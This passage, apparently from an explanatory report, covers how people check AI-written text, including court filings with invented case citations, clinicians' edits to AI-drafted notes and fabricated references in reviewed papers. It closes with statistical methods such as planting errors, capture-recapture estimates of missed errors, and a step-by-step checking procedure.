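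As an invented example, suppose people catch 95% of errors when an explanation points them out and 25% when it justifies them. If the model's explanations pointed out four errors in five and justified the rest, people would catch 81%, the same as the estimate for passages. If they pointed out only one in five, people would catch 39%, close to the estimate for explanations in the CSIRO experiment. So explanations from a good enough checker could work as well as passages and take less time. People would still be very likely to miss the errors it justified, and a model may well justify the same mistakes it makes when writing.

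Asking a model for arguments on both sides may reduce this danger. Irons and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people relied less on wrong advice when a model argued both for and against a claim, though they still relied on it to some extent.

Helping people find evidence and helping them decide overlap more than the theory implies. Theta's explanation recommended the wrong answer about Brazil but included the population figures that refuted it. A program that picks three paragraphs to show a reader also determines what the reader will not see. Irons and colleagues mention a 2024 study in which people worked faster with extracted passages than with the full text but missed more of the key information.

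The CSIRO experiment is therefore good evidence against showing people explanations a model wrote to defend an answer, but weaker evidence against showing them recommendations in general. To separate their effects, researchers would need an experiment in which the model is free to reject answers and only half the participants see the source passage next to its verdict. They would then count the errors that the model had wrongly accepted.

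## Checking at work and testing whether it works

Lawyers are responsible for the briefs they file, and doctors for the clinic notes they sign, whether or not AI drafted them. Reviewers check scientific papers before a conference accepts them. Records from courts, hospitals and conferences show how checking goes in practice, when the errors come from the model itself and can do real damage.

### Invented cases in court filings

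In June 2025, Steven Feldman, a lawyer for Affable Avenue, asked a federal court in New York to dismiss a trademark lawsuit. His brief cited 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, Judge Katherine Polk Failla describes how Feldman had checked the brief.

Feldman said he had no time to go to a law library to use Westlaw or Lexis, the main commercial databases of American law. He searched with Google and with vLex, a cheaper research service with some AI features. He then used AI to review the brief three times, with vLex, with the citation checker Paxton AI, and with AI once more "to check again". He never checked the citations himself. He suggested that the automated review had introduced the errors, but Failla did not believe him and concluded that AI had generated the invented cases.

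A lawyer for another defendant found at least 13 of them in only two days. He also found eight real cases that did not contain the words Feldman had quoted. Together these make up more than a third of the cases in the brief.

Feldman could have discovered that something was wrong without opening all 60. If he had tried to read five at random, he would have had a 75% chance of picking at least one that didn't exist. With ten, the chance rises to about 95%. A sample doesn't find every error, but one missing case is reason enough to look up the rest.

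Checking a cited case with more software is a poor substitute for opening the case itself. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, who found that AI tools for legal research hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, even though they look up documents before answering.

Feldman's next two filings each contained another false citation. In the first, he quoted an article about a real decision, *Mata v. Avianca*, but attributed the words to the decision itself. In the second, he cited a case called *Himmelstein v. Comcast* under a reference that belongs to an unrelated criminal appeal. Earlier briefs in the same lawsuit, and a letter of his own, had cited the correct Himmelstein case.

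He then sent the court a screenshot of a Google Scholar search as proof that his case existed. The correct case was the first result. The third had a similar name to the case he had cited, but it had a different reference and concerned credit reporting, not the consumer law he was writing about. Someone who checks only that a search returns something can easily mistake a result like this for confirmation.

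In February 2026, Failla struck out the filings and entered default judgment against Affable, so the client lost without a ruling on its arguments. She wrote that the court does not oppose using AI in legal work, but lawyers must read the cases they rely on. In October she also awarded $38,877.59 in fees and costs for the work of the lawyer who had reported the errors, according to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026).

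Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public list of such decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It held 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them American, according to Vaquill, a legal software vendor. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) estimated 712 at the end of 2025, so the list roughly tripled in less than ten months.

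Charlotin counts court decisions about content that generative AI invented, typically fake citations. He includes some decisions in which a party's use of AI was alleged but not confirmed, and he doesn't try to track fake citations that no court has ruled on. The total may have grown because more lawyers use AI, because judges and opponents now look harder for these errors, or both. The total doesn't measure how many filings were free of such errors. Citations of invented cases are probably overrepresented, since it is easier to prove that a case doesn't exist than that a real one fails to support an argument.

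### Clinicians' edits to AI drafts

Many clinics now use AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the note for the doctor to correct and sign. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 31 volunteer physicians at the University of California, Davis, in July and August 2024. The vendor's software measured how much the physicians changed 960 of the notes. They left 14.9% of these notes unedited. In the median note they changed 9.0% of the words, but individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

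The physicians also rated the quality of 356 drafts, usually on the day of the visit. They reported hallucinations in 11.5% and omissions in 18%. In 5.3%, they found an error that could do serious harm if uncorrected, such as a false statement that the patient had diabetes.

Physicians may have checked the notes they left unedited. Raters had no concerns about 68% of the drafts they rated, so there were probably more than enough good drafts to account for every unedited note. Taylor and colleagues did not match the edits to the ratings, so the unedited notes could have been the good drafts, the unchecked ones or a mixture.

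The amount of editing is also a poor measure of checking because a physician can remove a false diagnosis by changing two or three words, while rewriting a correct paragraph in a preferred style changes dozens.

In *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared 62,811 sections of AI-drafted clinical notes from University of California hospitals and clinics with the final versions. Clinicians deleted 216,199 sentences, added 165,939 and replaced 52,542.

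The apparent strong preference for deletion may partly reflect how the software counted edits. It recorded a replacement only when the old and new sentences were fairly similar, and counted a heavily reworded sentence as one deletion and one insertion. Even if every inserted sentence were a reworded version of a deleted one, about 50,000 deleted sentences would be left over, though clinicians may have merged some of these into other sentences.

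Zhou and colleagues also counted hedges, which were not counted in any of the collections of edits discussed earlier. When clinicians replaced text, they added 10,381 hedging terms and removed 6,990. These changes made 3,440 sections sound less certain and 2,516 sound more certain. The most frequent swap was from "likely" to "possibly", which clinicians made 71 times.

So professionals add hedges to AI text more often than they remove them. We can't tell from this what share of doubtful claims they soften. The list of hedging terms includes "or" and "if", which often have nothing to do with doubt, and a doctor who writes "likely" may be describing an unsettled diagnosis rather than questioning the software.

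For *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) closely read 200 edited notes and sorted 713 edited passages by content. A passage could belong to more than one category.

| What the edit concerned | Share of edited passages |
|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medication | 27.3% |
| Diagnosis | 25.9% |
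| Past medical history | 18.9% |
| Degree of certainty | 4.1% |

One edit changed the dose of an epilepsy drug from "one pump" to "500 mg". Another changed "due to" to "likely due to". Many edits added detail that a specialist would want. Guo and colleagues did not check whether the drafts were wrong or the edits were right. These percentages therefore show what clinicians changed, and only some of the changes corrected errors.

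In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) help explain why the two differ. They analysed 30,000 encounters in which clinicians had used a commercial AI scribe, and estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one edit that the software's inputs did not support. A doctor may know a test result that nobody mentioned during the recording, or may have spoken to the patient again afterwards. The draft can accurately reflect the software's inputs and still need the change. Several team members, including Jeong and Byun, have ties to Abridge, which develops AI for clinical notes.

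Hospitals also use AI to draft replies to patients' messages, and clinicians often reject the whole draft. At a New York health system, 75 professionals used 19.4% of the drafts, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). In a Dutch trial reported in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, 100 clinicians started from the draft for 58% of 919 messages. But they kept more than a tenth of the suggested text in only 43% of those replies, or about a quarter of all messages.

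In one Dutch example, the advice in the draft was for a patient with a stomach virus to wait three weeks after the symptoms before sending a stool sample. The clinician advised four weeks and explained what would happen if the result was high. The patient received little of the original draft, which would not be clear if it were simply counted as "used".

Neither result shows what share of messages clinicians sent unchanged. Medical Economics reported that 35% to 45% of the 20 physicians in the simulation described earlier sent the faulty drafts unedited, but the patients in that simulation were fictitious.

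People may filter out some errors just by choosing which drafts to use. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) applied an automatic error checker to 1,570 drafts, of which clinicians had used 132. The checker flagged 0.27 errors per used draft and 0.69 per discarded one. It checked the drafts before editing, so these figures don't show how many errors reached patients. It also counted a lack of empathy as an error.

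Hospitals also commonly use AI to help write discharge summaries. In one pilot, physicians put AI text into the final summary for 57% of 384 discharges, according to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026).

There is far less evidence about errors that survive editing. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, six physicians wrote discharge notes using AI drafts. One of the 50 drafts described a splint and a dressing that the patient had never received. Five of the physicians removed the error, and the least experienced one left it in. This is a single error in one study, so it is weak evidence of how often such errors survive in daily practice.

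An audit of the same 50 drafts found six omissions. When the physicians wrote notes on those patients without AI, 21 of their 36 notes left out the same item as the AI draft. Some omissions are therefore a matter of judgement, and restoring every missing detail will lengthen the note without making it safer.

### Invented references in reviewed papers

NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted 5,290 papers in 2025 after three to five experts had reviewed each one. At least 53 of them, about 1%, contained fabricated citations, according to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026).

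Invented references have appeared in papers at several conferences. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined all papers from three series of language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 papers cited at least one work that does not exist, and half of those papers came from the most recent conference. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found three invented references in the 2025 proceedings of the SIGCSE Technical Symposium and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

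The team behind that count began with 464 suspicious references from several publications and confirmed 30 as invented, in 14 papers. One of the 30 had the title and venue of a real paper but an entirely wrong list of authors, so someone who searched only for the title would have found the real paper and probably stopped checking. The other 434 could be ordinary mistakes, or fabrications that the team could not prove. So 30 is a minimum, and a suspicious reference is weak evidence against an author.

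These papers show that nobody caught the invented references before publication, but not whether a reviewer looked at the reference list and missed them, or concentrated on the research and assumed the authors had checked their sources.

They also give no failure rate, because the count leaves out the errors that reviewers caught. Suppose NeurIPS reviewers had spotted fabricated citations in 159 other papers, which the conference then rejected. They would have caught 159 of 212 affected papers, or 75%. If they had spotted fabricated citations in only six others, they would have caught about 10%. The published count would be 53 in both cases.

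Court records also leave out the errors people catch, since a lawyer who notices an invented case deletes it before filing. Edited clinical notes show what people changed but not what was wrong. To calculate a failure rate, an organisation needs texts in which it already knows where the errors are.

### Planting errors

The most direct way to get such texts is to put errors into them, as the researchers in the detection experiments did. An organisation can do this with its own documents and staff:

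1. Take some AI drafts that someone has already checked carefully against the sources.
2. Change some of the claims, imitating mistakes that have turned up in the organisation's own work.
3. Give the drafts to the usual checkers, with their usual time and tools.
4. Count the planted errors they catch and the correct claims they reject.
5. Destroy the altered drafts, or correct them, before anyone can use them.

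The last step matters most in medicine, where the test should use copies and never live patient records.

Suppose checkers catch 13 of 20 planted errors. The detection rate in the test is 65%, but 20 errors are too few to estimate the general rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 41% to 85%. Checkers would catch 13 or more of the 20 errors only 2.5% of the time if the true rate were 41%, and 13 or fewer equally rarely if it were 85%, so any rate between these two is reasonably compatible with the result.

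| Planted errors caught | Detection rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 13 of 20 | 65% | 41–85% |
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 56–94% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 83–100% |
| 65 of 100 | 65% | 55–74% |
| 130 of 200 | 65% | 58–72% |

Halving the width of the confidence interval requires testing with about four times as many errors. Someone who catches all 20 errors in a test could still miss one in six on average. If a team catches 13 of 20 before a training course and 16 of 20 after, the improvement could easily be luck.

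The calculation treats every planted error as a separate trial with the same chance of being caught. If one checker handles all 20, the result describes only that person. If the errors come from only two or three documents, a tired checker may miss several at once, and the interval understates the uncertainty. Spreading the errors over many documents, checkers and days helps with both problems. It also keeps errors rare enough that checkers don't expect one on every page.

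False alarms need counting too. If the same drafts contain 180 correct claims and the checkers reject 18, the false-alarm rate is 10%, with an interval of about 6% to 15%.

The result depends largely on which errors are planted. A test that contains only invented cases would not show whether lawyers notice when a real case lacks the quoted words. A test for an AI scribe should include omissions, the most frequent problem in the Davis trial. A checker who only goes through the claims on the page will miss them. To plant an omission, the organisers delete a finding from the draft and see whether the doctor puts it back.

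It is fair to tell staff that such tests take place, but this may make them more careful than usual, which would make the measured rate too high. Announcing that tests will happen at some point during the year should distort the rate less than announcing a specific date.

Planted errors also make routine statistics easier to interpret. Taylor and colleagues recommend watching the share of notes that physicians leave unedited or edit heavily, as an early sign that they have become less vigilant. But if the unedited share rises from 15% to 30%, the drafts may have improved. If checkers still catch about as many planted errors as before, better drafts are the more likely explanation. If they catch far fewer, they are checking less well, which the editing figures alone would not have shown.

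### Estimating what two reviewers missed

An organisation can plant errors to measure how well its checkers find them. To estimate how many errors remain in a particular document, it can compare the errors found by two people who review the document independently. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping.

Suppose the first reviewer finds 12 errors, the second finds 10, and 8 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found 8 of the first reviewer's 12, which suggests a detection rate of two thirds. If the 10 errors on the second list are two thirds of all the errors, the document contains 15:

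12 × 10 / 8 = 15

Together the reviewers found 12 + 10 − 8 = 14 different errors, so one is probably still missing.

With numbers this small, the estimate is rough. If the lists had shared seven errors instead of eight, the estimate would be about 17 errors in total, with two still to find. If they had shared nine, it would be about 13, with almost none left. An estimate that one error probably remains is a reason to look again, but finding one more doesn't guarantee that none are left.

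The method assumes that the errors the first reviewer catches are no easier than average for the second to catch. In practice, both are likely to catch the obvious errors and miss the subtle ones. Suppose the document also contains ten real references that don't support the text, and both reviewers check only whether each reference exists. Their lists would be the same as before, and the estimate would still be 15, although the true total is 25. They would believe one error remained when there were 11.

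The same thing happens to a lesser degree when some errors are merely harder for both reviewers to catch. Suppose a document has 20 easy errors and 20 hard ones, and each reviewer has an 80% chance of catching each easy error and a 20% chance of catching each hard one.

| | Easy errors | Hard errors | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the document | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Found by each reviewer, on average | 16 | 4 | 20 |
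| Found by both, on average | 12.8 | 0.8 | 13.6 |
| Missed by both, on average | 0.8 | 12.8 | 13.6 |

The estimate from these averages is 20 × 20 / 13.6, or about 29 errors in total. The reviewers have found 26.4 different errors between them, so they would expect about three more, but nearly 14 remain.

Each reviewer catches half of the errors. If their successes were unrelated, both would catch the same quarter of the errors, or ten. They actually share 13.6 because they both catch the same easy errors. The estimate is divided by the number of shared errors, so the extra overlap makes it too small. Reviewers who talk to each other or see each other's marks also increase the overlap, which makes the document look cleaner than it is.

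False alarms make the estimate too high. If each reviewer in the first example also marked two correct claims as wrong, and not the same two, the calculation would give 14 × 12 / 8 = 21. Someone must therefore confirm each error before counting it. The estimate is also too high when the reviewers tend to notice different kinds of error. A lawyer who notices wrong cases and an accountant who notices wrong figures may find few of the same errors, even if together they have found nearly all of them.

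To find out whether the two reviewers share a blind spot, someone can plant a few errors of the suspected kind, since the reviewers' lists alone can't show it. In the example with the ten unsupported references, planting five more would be enough, because reviewers who check only whether references exist would miss all five. Reviewers should also use different methods where they can, with one reading the sources and the other repeating the calculations.

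### A procedure for one document

Someone with an hour to check a single AI-written document can follow the five steps below without using statistics. The most useful checks come first. Separate evidence supports each step, but it doesn't show how well the steps work together.

1. **List the claims.** Split each sentence into its separate claims, because a wrong one can sit among correct ones, as in the sentence about SimpleQA. Write down anything important that the document ought to mention as well, since physicians in the Davis trial reported omissions more often than hallucinations.

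2. **Open the source for the claims that matter most.** Start with those that would do the most harm if they were wrong. For clinical notes, Guo and colleagues recommend a fixed routine that covers medication names and doses, details of tests and procedures, the patient's identity, and how certain a diagnosis sounds. Read the relevant passage instead of stopping once the source turns up, because Feldman's brief quoted eight real cases for words they did not contain. Another AI program's approval doesn't count as opening the source. In the CSIRO experiment, people with the full article caught far more wrong answers than those with a model's explanation.

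3. **Question the event before its details.** Ask whether the thing happened at all before checking when, where or how. Two of the people who edited Don Featherstone's biography adjusted the date of a Hall of Fame induction that probably never took place. A doctor who corrected the type of splint in the emergency department's draft would have made the same mistake, because the patient had no splint.

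4. **Correct the claim.** If the source gives the right answer, use it. If it doesn't, delete the claim unless a vaguer version is both useful and very likely to be true, which under the scoring used earlier meant more than 80% likely. Hedge when the evidence itself is uncertain, as the clinicians did who changed "due to" to "likely due to", and name the part that is in doubt.

5. **Re-read the corrected text.** Check every new reference and figure as carefully as the old ones. Feldman's later filings contained new false citations even though he knew that the court was examining his work. Then read the sentences around each change, because they may still depend on the claim that has gone. Even light copyediting can break the link between a sentence and its source, as Wikipedia's rules warn. The final reading is also a chance to catch what the first one missed. In the InkSync experiment, a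 separate audit of the finished emails caught many of the errors that were left.
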